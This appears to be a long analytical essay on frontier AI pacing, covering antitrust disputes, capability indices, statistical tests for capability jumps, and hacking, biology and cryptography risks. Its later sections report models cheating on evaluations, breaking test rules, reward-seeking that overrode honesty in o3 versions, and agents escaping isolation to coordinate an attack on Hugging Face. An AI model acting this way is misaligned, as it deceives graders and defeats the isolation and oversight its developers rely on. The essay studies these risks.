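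Companies that agree among themselves to slow down may break antitrust law. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a class action that four consumers filed on 18 September against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. Their evidence consists almost entirely of public statements. Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The complaint does not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

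AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, which the Trump administration dismissed as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The lawyer Evan Miller responds more mildly in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. He thinks companies already have several ways to work together on safety with some legal protection.

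The antitrust problem mainly affects joint promises. Anthropic needed no rival's agreement to adopt its 14-day wait. If Congress required all developers to wait, developers would be obeying a law instead of making a pact, and the plaintiffs' point that no agency had compelled the companies to slow down would no longer apply.

### Promises that a company can withdraw

Anthropic can end its experiment at any time. Amodei says the wait may grow longer, but because it is voluntary it could also shrink, and the company withdrew a much larger promise in February 2026. Under his plan, embedded evaluators (outsiders with access much like an employee's) could report that a company had used a new model for research on day 5, but they could not stop the company from changing the rule.

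Many people distrust Anthropic's promises. On 18 November, the day before the company went public, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories say that Anthropic warns of self-improving AI "yet races to build it first", uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, and has "quietly weakened" its safety pledges. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November.

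"Weakened" is a fair description of the February change, but "quietly" is not, because Anthropic announced the change and explained its reasons. The list of names is better evidence of distrust of the company than of support for any particular remedy, because it includes both Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, and Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of faster AI development. The statement proposes no pause or waiting period, and it came 12 days before Anthropic announced its own.

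### Critics who want training to stop

Other critics accept the danger Amodei describes but think his response is far too small. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes that AI might escape human control after six more generations. Six 14-day waits would then gain 84 days, and he calls even that optimistic. In his view, a company that may be about to destroy the world should stop regardless of what its competitors do.

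Amodei replies in Part 2 that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, he expects it to bring great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He writes that with the right choices, they can make the risks "very small".

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Amodei asserts this last belief without arguing for it. He calls it the "operational excellence" theory, which holds that good engineering and moderate caution will be enough. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems, apart from the economic and social effects. He also agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions. But he doubts that the same methods will be enough for superintelligence.

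Mowshowitz also criticizes what Amodei calls the "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic's good practices put pressure on other companies to copy them. In Amodei's example, new employees tell the companies they rejected that they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, and those companies become more interested in it. Mowshowitz likes this effect, but replies that a company at the front of the field also pushes its rivals to build superintelligence sooner. Amodei admits this tension and that a company can lead by example from second place, though with less force. That weakens the case for a short wait, since Anthropic might still keep much of its influence if it waited longer than 14 days and lost first place.

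Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China. He would resume only if those talks failed and China's government seemed determined to race to superintelligence, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China. Unlike Amodei, he doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence with high confidence. Much of the dispute over stopping depends on that estimate. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible, but outsiders could hold the company to this only if it specified in advance what evidence would lead it to that conclusion.

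## Whether a real jump can be told from noise

A jump rule and a speed limit both require measuring how much better a new model is than the last. But scores also change for reasons that have little to do with skill, such as the choice of questions, the computer a test ran on, or luck. Anthropic's measurements of Claude Mythos Preview are an unusually detailed public attempt to separate a real jump from this noise, and the company's later models provide a check on those measurements.

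### How a capability index is built

Single benchmarks wear out, because models soon answer nearly every question correctly. A capability index gets around this by placing models and benchmarks on one scale. Anthropic adapted its index from one by the research group Epoch AI, which uses a method that Ho and colleagues described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Each model has an ability, each benchmark has a difficulty, and the expected score depends on the gap between them:

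score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k × (ability − difficulty)))

The constant *k* sets how steeply scores rise with ability on that benchmark. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty is expected to score 50%. A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known scores. Exam designers also use this technique, which is called item response theory. Not every model has to take every benchmark. Anthropic's fit in April 2026 used about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks.

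The formula shows why the strongest models are the hardest to measure. Suppose two models have abilities of 165 and 170, and a 200-question benchmark has difficulty 150 and *k* = 0.3. The weaker model should get about 198 questions right and the stronger one 199 or 200, a difference that could easily disappear by chance. If the benchmark's difficulty is 165, they should get about 100 and 164 right. Anthropic had few benchmarks hard enough for Mythos Preview, so the model's score came with a wide margin of error.

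Anthropic estimated that margin by repeating the fit 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. This can understate the uncertainty. For a simple average of unrelated benchmarks, the spread across such samples is only half the usual standard error, because the samples overlap so much. Resampling also can't reveal a bias in which benchmarks the company tracks. Anthropic called benchmark selection its greatest uncertainty, since a different reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker.

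### Testing for a bend in the trend

To find out whether progress had sped up, Anthropic plotted its index scores against time, kept only the models that had set a new company record, and fitted a line in two pieces. The slope ratio is the later slope divided by the earlier one, so 1 means no change. Anthropic tried a breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3. The slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the break one model later, at Opus 4.6.

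The range is this wide because the later piece contains so few models. Suppose a developer normally gains 16 points a year, then releases a model that scores 8 points more than one from two months earlier. A line through those two models rises at 48 points a year, which gives a ratio of 3. If the later piece starts four months sooner, it also includes 5.3 points of ordinary progress. The line then rises 13.3 points in six months, or 26.7 a year, and the ratio drops to 1.7.

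The ratio also depends on the release date. If the company had published the same model a month later, the ratio would have been 2 instead of 3, and a month earlier it would have been 6. The date chosen for a model can easily vary by that much, since Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April. A slope ratio calculated from only two or three models is a poor trigger for any rule.

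Distance from the old trend is a steadier measure. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which came out nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic fitted a single line through its eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6. The line rises by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it and Opus 4.7 was 1.0 above, which Anthropic considered ordinary variation. Dividing by the slope turns these distances into time:

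- Mythos Preview: 5.8 ÷ 13.6 × 12 ≈ 5 months ahead of trend
- Opus 4.7: 1.0 ÷ 13.6 × 12 ≈ 1 month ahead of trend

A later fit put Mythos Preview's score at 158.9, with a 95% range from 156.2 to 162.8. If the gap to the trend is uncertain by the same amount, it could be anywhere from 3.1 to 9.7 points, or roughly three to nine months. Even three months is much larger than Opus 4.7's gap of one month, so the jump was probably real, but the five-month estimate of its size is very rough.

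### A single step or a faster pace

A model above the trend might be a single step up, after which progress continues at its old rate, or the start of faster progress. Nobody can tell which on the day of release. If it was a single step, later models should stay about as far above the old trend as the first one was, but if progress has sped up, the gap should keep widening.

The scores of Anthropic's next models seemed to fit a single jump. Mythos 5 scored 161.3, 2.4 points more than Mythos Preview, and was about as far above the old trend line as Mythos Preview had been. Anthropic argued that the gap would have widened if gains were feeding into one another. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 162.1, making it the first Opus model to beat the old trend, but its margin of error overlapped heavily with that of Mythos 5, and Anthropic called the picture inconclusive. By 1 September, in the system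 card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the evidence pointed to a one-time jump that had shifted the whole trend upward.

A rough calculation gives that reading some support. Mythos Preview scored 158.9 in April. At the old rate of progress, a model would score about 164 by 1 September, and at twice that rate it would score about 170. Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0, with a range from 158.2 to 169.0. The old rate fits much better, but the top of the range almost reaches the 170 predicted for the doubled rate.

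The index itself also makes the comparison less certain, because Anthropic refits the whole index whenever it adds models and benchmarks. Between the summer and September, Mythos 5's score fell from 161.3 to 159.5 and Opus 5's from 162.1 to 160.7, although neither model had changed. At 13.6 points a year, Mythos 5's drop equals about seven weeks of progress.

Later that September, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, and by November Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI speeding up research. Both statements can be consistent with the index, because Anthropic had warned that its internal measures lag and would have trouble detecting a very recent acceleration. Its August Risk Report also discussed two internal models that the company did not plan to release. The published chart appears to leave them out, and a trend line through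 released models can look steady even after a jump inside the company.

### Why Anthropic credited its researchers

The slope ratio cannot show what caused a jump, and the cause mattered because Anthropic's threshold for a doubled rate of progress applies only when AI causes the doubling. The company's most direct evidence was the interviews mentioned earlier, which indicated that its researchers had made the advances without significant help from AI. It also pointed out that the bend reflects the work that went into Mythos Preview, so any help from AI came from earlier models. Mythos Preview's own effect could appear only in later models.

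Some staff had claimed in the first weeks that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. When Anthropic followed up, the contributions were real but smaller than they had seemed. In some cases the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified. (Anthropic acknowledged a selection bias here, because it had checked only the positive claims.)

Technical staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. But Anthropic put the effect on overall progress below 2×, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas at scale. It estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain of roughly 40×, about ten times what staff had reported. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought a fourfold speedup of the staff would make progress about 1.75 times as fast.

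Those figures imply very different views of how much researchers' output matters. Assume that progress grows as a fixed power of that output:

| | Power | Effect of 4× productivity | Productivity needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's estimate | 0.19 | 1.3× | 40× |
| Greenblatt's estimate | 0.40 | 1.75× | 5.6× |

By Anthropic's figures, the company was far from its threshold in April, but by Greenblatt's it needed only a modest further improvement. The answer also depends heavily on whether the staff were right about the fourfold gain. METR suspected that they had overestimated it, in an assessment that Anthropic published in September. If the true gain was twofold, even Greenblatt's exponent would give only about 1.3× progress.

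### A jump for Anthropic or for the whole industry

Outsiders also disagreed about whether Mythos Preview was ahead of the field or Anthropic had partly been catching up. The writer Ramez Naam used Claude to convert Anthropic's scores to Epoch's public scale and got a less impressive jump. The conversion was shaky, since its figure for at least one older model, Claude 3 Opus, did not match the public score. Greenblatt speculated that Anthropic had scaled up or improved pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text.

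In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Mowshowitz similarly took Opus 4.7's position on the old line as a sign that Mythos Preview was above the line because it was larger. A company gets that kind of gain when it moves up to a larger class of model, and then has to wait until it can move up again. But size cannot fully explain later progress, because by July Opus 5 had matched Mythos 5 on the index without belonging to the larger class.

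Epoch AI's public scores give some support to the catching-up view. *Claude Opus 4.7* gives a score of 156 to Anthropic's best model of February 2026, 160 to an OpenAI model from early March, and 157 to Opus 4.7. Anthropic's released models were 3 or 4 points behind OpenAI's around the time it announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic's own index is not directly comparable, but if Mythos Preview gained roughly 8 points over Opus 4.6 on a similar scale, about half of that gain would have brought Anthropic level with OpenAI.

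Under a rule that calls for review after a sudden gain, a developer that catches up with a rival has still jumped. Its tests and safeguards were built for its own weaker models, and the rival's experience does not change them. That experience can make the jump less alarming, because if another company has already run a model of similar ability for months, people know more about the harm such models do in practice. For anyone worried about how fast society must adapt, only the part of the gain beyond the industry's previous best matters.

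### Jumps that come from the measurement

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) described many tasks on which small models did hardly better than chance and larger ones suddenly succeeded. It called these abilities emergent because nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models. A year later, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these leaps came from the way researchers scored the answers.

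Suppose five models each have to produce a 10-digit number. Each model's accuracy per digit is 10 percentage points higher than the previous model's, and errors in different digits are independent.

| Digits correct | Average number of wrong digits | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 4 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3 | 3% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |

Progress is perfectly steady when measured by the number of wrong digits, but the share of fully correct answers stays near zero for the first three models and then climbs steeply. A small test exaggerates the jump, because the second model will more often than not score zero on 100 questions. Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the emergent abilities they examined in a large collection of benchmarks appeared under just two measures, both of which give no partial credit. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic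 by how far each answer was from the correct one, most of the sudden jumps became smooth curves.

This is a good reason to distrust a jump on a single all-or-nothing test, but a weaker reason to ignore it. If attack code works only when every part is correct, the climb from 3% to 35% is what matters to the victim, even if the underlying skill improved smoothly. The smoother measure would have let the developer see the climb coming, but the developer would have had to choose that measure beforehand. Researchers often choose it afterward, when they already know which skill improved.

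Measurement errors can also hide a jump. In one Anthropic test, the model has to make a small language model train faster, and its score is the speedup it achieves. In earlier runs, the virtual machines could have different processors, which affected the results. When Anthropic repeated the test in June 2026 on a single processor type, Mythos Preview's average speedup rose from 42× to 61× and another model's score rose by 59%, while Opus 4.6 barely moved from 30×. Mythos Preview's gain over Opus 4.6 had looked like 41% but was closer to 98%.

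Models can inflate scores by cheating. In the same test, Mythos Preview moved the work outside the timed part of the program. In a forecasting task, it found the grader's answers and trained on them. Anthropic excluded those attempts from its results. It had not seen either trick in these tests before, and a developer that checks only for known tricks could mistake a new one for a real jump in skill.

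Mythos Preview also treated a chance result as progress. After optimizing a program, it ran about 160 more experiments, most of them on identical code, and recorded a run of 7.473 microseconds as a new best when the typical time was about 7.58. That run was about two standard deviations faster than usual. If run times follow a bell curve, three or four of 160 runs should be that fast by chance. A developer makes the same error when it tests many versions of a model and reports the best one.

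### Best performance and consistent performance

The same release can look different depending on whether it is judged by the model's best attempt or its usual one. METR measures this with time horizons. It estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon, which requires success four times in five, is always shorter.

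If a model is equally likely to fail in any hour of work, its chance of finishing a task of *t* hours is 0.5^(*t* ÷ *H*), where *H* is its 50% horizon. METR put that horizon at about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. On this simple assumption, the other horizons would be:

| Success rate required | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3.9 hours |
| 90% | 1.8 hours |
| 99% | 10 minutes |

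The assumption is fairly accurate at 80%. In its first paper on the method, in 2025, METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. The formula predicts an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

If the formula held exactly, every horizon would double together, and it would not matter which one a developer watched. Real models don't follow it exactly. On the corrected training test, Opus 4.8 averaged a speedup of 33×, compared with 51× for its predecessor, Opus 4.7. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 typically stopped after one further round of improvements and judged the result good enough, although its best attempts came close to the best of Opus 4.7. The new model therefore looked much worse by its average but almost unchanged by its best attempts, and a user who insisted on more rounds might have recovered most of the difference. Conversely,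 a new model might appear to have jumped in ability when it was only more persistent than the last.

An average over single tries can also hide a change in consistency. Suppose two models each answer 90 of 100 questions correctly on average. The first always fails the same 10 questions, while the second has a 10% chance of failing any question. If a question counts only when the model gets it right five times in a row, the first model still scores 90 and the second about 59. A developer who replaced the second model with the first would see no gain on single tries.

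Long tasks can become too easy, just as short benchmarks do. METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved. METR thought the results were consistent with roughly on-trend progress, but the tasks were too few and too easy to establish an upper limit on what the model could do. A large jump and a small one may produce nearly the same score on such a test.

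### When forecasters are regularly surprised

If forecasters are surprised at every release, another surprise is weak evidence about the latest model. Suppose a team's last five forecasts were too low by 6, 7, 5, 8 and 6 points, and its next is too low by 7. That result is ordinary, because the team's average miss is 6.4 points and the misses usually vary by about 1, but it would look like a jump to someone who compared it only with the forecast. A miss of 14 would stand out even after subtracting the average miss.

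Correcting a forecast for past misses works only if the bias is stable. When progress keeps accelerating, each straight-line forecast will fall further short than the last, so the forecaster needs to fit a curve instead. But if the curve were steep enough to allow for every sudden gain, no result would exceed the forecast and trigger a review.

The forecast should come from the staff who train and test the model. Company leaders have commercial reasons to predict fast progress, and a forecast that is too high can hide a real jump. The developer should also keep a record of how often the staff's forecasts are right.

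### What a usable test would need

The developer has to write down its forecast before it sees any results. Anthropic had no such forecast from its index for Mythos Preview, because it introduced the index with that model and fitted the old trend when it already knew the new score. It partly corrected for this by recalculating the index as it would have stood at earlier releases, but it still chose the benchmarks, the breakpoints and the shape of the trend line knowing the outcome.

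The forecast also needs an error band, which must be wider when there are few past forecasts. The table below shows how many standard deviations above the average past miss the band must reach so that only 1 release in 40 would exceed it by chance. It assumes that past misses are independent and follow a bell curve.

| Past forecasts | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| 3 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 3.0 |
| 8 | 2.5 |
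| 20 | 2.1 |

The developer in the earlier example has five past models, an expected gain of 5 points and a usual miss of about 1 point. If its past misses average out to zero, a gain of 7 points lies inside the band and a gain of 14 lies far outside it. The band is wider when the forecast comes from extending a fitted line. With a line through eight evenly spaced models, the next model would have to miss by about 3.1 times the usual scatter to fall outside the band. Mythos Preview's 5.8 points would meet that threshold if Anthropic's earlier models were typically within about 1.9 points of the line, which is plausible given how steady Anthropic says the trend was.

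Using several benchmarks protects against a fluke in any one of them, but it also creates more chances for a false alarm. If 20 unrelated benchmarks each have a 1-in-40 chance of a false alarm, there is a 40% chance of at least one. If the rule requires alarms on at least three of the 20, the chance of meeting it by luck falls to about 1%. Real benchmarks overlap, so their false alarms tend to occur together, and the true chance of getting three would be higher.

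The measures should include some long, open-ended work, because models with equal index scores can differ a great deal on it. Anthropic tested two models with indistinguishable index scores, Mythos 5 and an early version of Opus 5, on a 24-hour project to design 30 proteins. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. One run of Opus 5 delivered 17 after giving up part of the goal, and the other delivered none because the model got stuck checking its own work. Anthropic made only three runs, so this is suggestive at best.

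Mythos 5.1, by contrast, was on the shifted trend by Anthropic's index, but METR found that its result on one AI research task, training a small model as fast as possible, was consistent with an above-trend gain in specific research skills. METR thought Anthropic might have trained the model on similar tasks. METR also found that the model was below expert level on two tests that required more judgment. Under a rule that requires several unrelated measures to agree, this would not count as a general jump, though it might justify a closer look at AI research.

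Finally, someone should repeat the measurement with new questions, fixed hardware and a check for cheating. Mythos Preview did well by this standard. For the launch of Opus 4.8, Anthropic recalculated the scores from 11 evaluations instead of the 25 used for earlier launches, and Mythos Preview still scored 4.2 points higher than Opus 4.7. The later Mythos models also stayed above the old line. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation for the jump, but some of the evidence was not available until September.

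A developer cannot wait that long to decide whether staff may use a model. It can require less evidence to start a review than to continue one. A single index score outside the band would be enough for a hold of a few days while the developer repeats the tests. If the result falls back inside the band, the hold ends, so a false alarm delays use by a few days. If the tests are too easy to give a clear answer, the developer would have to find harder ones before it could treat an unremarkable score as reassuring.

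## Whether better reasoning makes a model more dangerous

A developer that has confirmed a jump in reasoning still doesn't know whether the model is more dangerous. That depends on whether the gain extends to harmful skills, such as hacking, and whether the model's conduct has also changed. When something goes wrong, the causes may include better reasoning, training that rewarded the wrong thing, or a test environment that failed to contain the model, and a jump in reasoning is direct evidence only of the first.

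### Simulated company networks

The best evidence on hacking comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before and after release. It builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must break into on its own over many steps. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended network in which the institute had planted a way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

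The institute then spent five months building Zero Energy, a better-defended network with no planted way in, and expected it to stay difficult for some time. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run. The times and costs below come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

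| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A model that succeeds 78% of the time would still succeed twelve times in a row about once in 20 tries, so twelve successes in twelve runs do not prove that a model never fails. But the contrast with Sol, which OpenAI had released only in July, is too large to be luck.

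The test conditions matter more for judging real attacks than for comparing the models. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup error also gave the models more internal access than AISI intended, roughly as if an attacker already had a foothold. The range was also smaller than most corporate networks, so it had fewer ways in but less to search. None of these conditions easily explains why the Astra models succeeded where Sol failed, although AISI says Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompts.

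This is about as close as the public evidence comes to showing an effect of better reasoning. The Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before. The institute had already concluded from GPT-5.5 that hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of general gains in programming and autonomy. But OpenAI may also have trained the newer models on more security work, and testing the finished models cannot separate the effect of that training from the effect of better reasoning.

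Single tasks gave much less warning. The security company Irregular compared Astra with Sol in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* and found that Astra scored 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, against 85% for Sol. By the earlier formula for long tasks, a model with 85% reliability per step would finish a 20-step attack 4% of the time, and one with 99% would finish it 82% of the time. (Irregular's tasks are not the steps of an AISI range, so this is only an illustration.)

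Astra was barely better than Sol at avoiding detection, scoring 52% on Irregular's evasion tasks to Sol's 51%. A model could therefore be much better at breaking into an unwatched network but no better at staying hidden in a watched one, and a single hacking score would hide that difference. Irregular also found no successful attacks against fully hardened targets, while OpenAI and AISI both say Astra can defeat hardened ones, so "hardened" evidently covers a wide range of defenses.

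### Whether Mythos was a jump in hacking

If hacking is a by-product of general ability, a model that jumps in general ability should also jump in hacking, as Mythos Preview did. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into an index and put the model about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Anthropic's index of general ability had put Mythos Preview roughly five months ahead of Anthropic's own trend. The two indices use different baselines, so the two-month difference is weak evidence that hacking jumped more than general ability, but the general jump was a decent guide to the jump in hacking.

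The jump in reasoning showed less clearly which part of hacking had improved. Epoch AI separates finding a flaw from exploiting it, and the benchmarks mostly measure exploitation. The evidence on finding flaws comes from the number that companies reported. In April, 21 notable organizations reported 142% more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 baseline, and in May 262% more, just as Mythos Preview reached selected companies. But Anthropic was also offering those companies up to $100 million in free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent as much on running them.

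The experience of curl, which is widely used and heavily audited software, suggests as much. After its maintainers had already used several AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The model's clearest advantage in this kind of work may be that it wastes less of people's time, because it can check whether a suspected flaw is real by trying to exploit it.

Early testers disagreed about Mythos Preview partly because they had tested different versions. Epoch AI found that an early version was very close to GPT-5.5, and that the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. A developer that reviewed only the early version would have underestimated the model it eventually shared.

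So far, unusual attacks have not increased in step with AI's abilities. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that by September there had been record numbers of software fixes but no comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The agency said that none of the weaknesses were new and that attackers were mostly combining freely available frameworks with cheap open models or illegally resold access. This fits the skeptics' view that access and poor defenses matter more than the latest model. But it is weak evidence that the latest models are safe, because their developers restrict the most dangerous uses and attackers may get similar abilities later.

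### Biology

In biology, models have improved much faster at answering questions than at helping people do laboratory work, as far as anyone has been able to measure. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting and colleagues, 2025) asked practical questions about laboratory virology. Expert virologists scored about 22% on questions chosen to match their specialties, while OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored about 44% on the test. This is good evidence that models can provide knowledge that used to take years of specialist experience to learn.

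*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomized trial, tested whether such knowledge helps beginners. In the trial, 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks, either with AI models and the internet or with the internet alone. About 5% of those with AI models completed the core series, compared with 7% of those without. The researchers estimated that the models made success on a typical single task 1.4 times as likely, but the uncertainty range, 0.74 to 2.6 times, includes both a hindrance and a large benefit.

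So few people completed the series that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Its models date from mid-2025 and are now far behind current ones. It also did not measure the effect on experts, who already have the manual skill and may be limited by knowledge or planning. Better reasoning probably increases the danger from experts more than the danger from beginners. A jump in general reasoning is therefore a reason to repeat the biological tests, but it is a weaker predictor of danger in biology than in hacking, where the model can do all the work itself.

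### Cryptography

The security of a cipher depends on a mathematical problem that nobody knows how to solve quickly, so a model that is good enough at mathematics could weaken it without any training in hacking. In *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026), the two companies discussed weaknesses they had found and reported to the US government. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

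Outsiders cannot judge how serious the weaknesses are while the findings remain restricted. The companies' account is still the clearest case of a danger that follows from reasoning itself. None of the capability thresholds described earlier specifically covers breaking ciphers, so a developer that watched only its listed dangers might have treated a large gain in mathematics as harmless. However, a jump rule would have triggered a review only if the gain had exceeded the forecast, and steady progress in mathematics could have led to the same discoveries.

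Early warning is valuable here because replacing a widely used cipher takes years. SecurityWeek notes that the US National Security Agency has called for a faster move to ciphers that should withstand quantum computers.

### Fewer failures, worse failures

Ability alone does not determine how a model behaves. Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model but said it probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk of its models. One reason is that people give a more capable model more work and check it less. A more skilled model can also do more damage each time it fails, so risk can rise even if the workload and supervision stay the same.

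Expected harm is the failure rate multiplied by the average severity. In this invented example, harm is in arbitrary units:

| | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per 10,000 tasks | 100 | 40 |
| Average harm per failure | 10 | 50 |
| Total harm | 1,000 | 2,000 |

The later model fails 60% less often, but each failure does twice as much harm on average, so its total harm is 20% lower than the earlier model's. Average harm per failure would have had to rise by more than a factor of 2.5 for the later model to do more harm in total.

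An average can also fail to show where the harm comes from. Suppose 39 of the later model's 40 failures cause 10 units of harm each and the last causes 1,610. That last failure accounts for four fifths of the harm, but a test of 500 tasks has only a 5% chance of including it. Staff would expect about two failures in the test, compared with five for the earlier model, and would reasonably report that alignment had improved.

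Something like this may have happened with Mythos Preview. According to *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, the final version attempted destructive actions in only 0.3% of cases in one of Anthropic's tests. The worst behavior appeared in monitored internal use, after the 24-hour review. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* concludes that developers should rely less on tests before deployment and more on gradual rollout, live monitoring and repeated authorization. That makes sense for rare failures if the first one is not catastrophic.

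In this case, better reasoning and other skills made the failures more severe, while training probably made them rarer. A sudden gain in reasoning is some evidence of how severe a model's failures would be, but very little evidence of how often they would happen.

AISI's figures on cheating support that. Its hacking tests restrict how a model may reach the answer, and all five models it examined sometimes broke the rules. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview, the model whose reasoning had suddenly improved, cheated least, in 7.8% of runs. Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% and GPT-5.4 in 14.1% of its 475 runs. The differences among OpenAI's three models could be due to chance if each had a similar number of runs.

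Cheating can also distort measurements of ability, as it did in Anthropic's tests. METR (2026) estimated Sol's 50% horizon at about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success, though the higher figure is far beyond what METR's tasks can measure reliably.

### Training that teaches a model to please its grader

Developers improve reasoning largely through reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's answers and training favors those that score well. A model might learn to do what its developer wants, or only what it predicts will score well. Its behavior looks the same in either case as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants.

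Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They made two copies of a model and trained each on a different set of invented documents about its grader. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, these preferences were swapped. They then gave both copies a task that could be finished only by breaking a promise to be honest. A model that isn't seeking the grader's reward should behave similarly in both cases.

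The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that aimed to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke promise when grader rewarded finishing | Broke promise when grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Training had made the model's honesty depend on what it thought would score well, rather than simply making it less honest. In coding tests, later versions also tended to side more with the grader against users or developers, but their behavior changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

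This is mainly an effect of the training method. In a separate experiment, Højmark and colleagues compared an open model, gpt-oss-120b, with a version that others had trained to cheat on tests. The average shift toward the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original and 86 in the version trained to cheat, so training can produce the problem without better reasoning. Reasoning probably also contributes, since a model has to work out the grader's preference before it can aim for it.

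Better reasoning and worse conduct can come from the same training run, which is the best argument for treating a jump in reasoning as a warning about conduct. If a developer gets an unexpected gain by doing much more reinforcement learning, that training may also have taught the model to please graders. There is less reason to suspect this if the gain came from a larger model or better data. The cause of a jump may therefore be a better guide to conduct than its size, and the developer usually knows the cause. The percentages for the o3 versions don't carry over to finished products, because those versions had no safety training and were not the released model.

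### The Hugging Face attack

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 also seem to have cared about their grader. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation, rather than to steal the answers.

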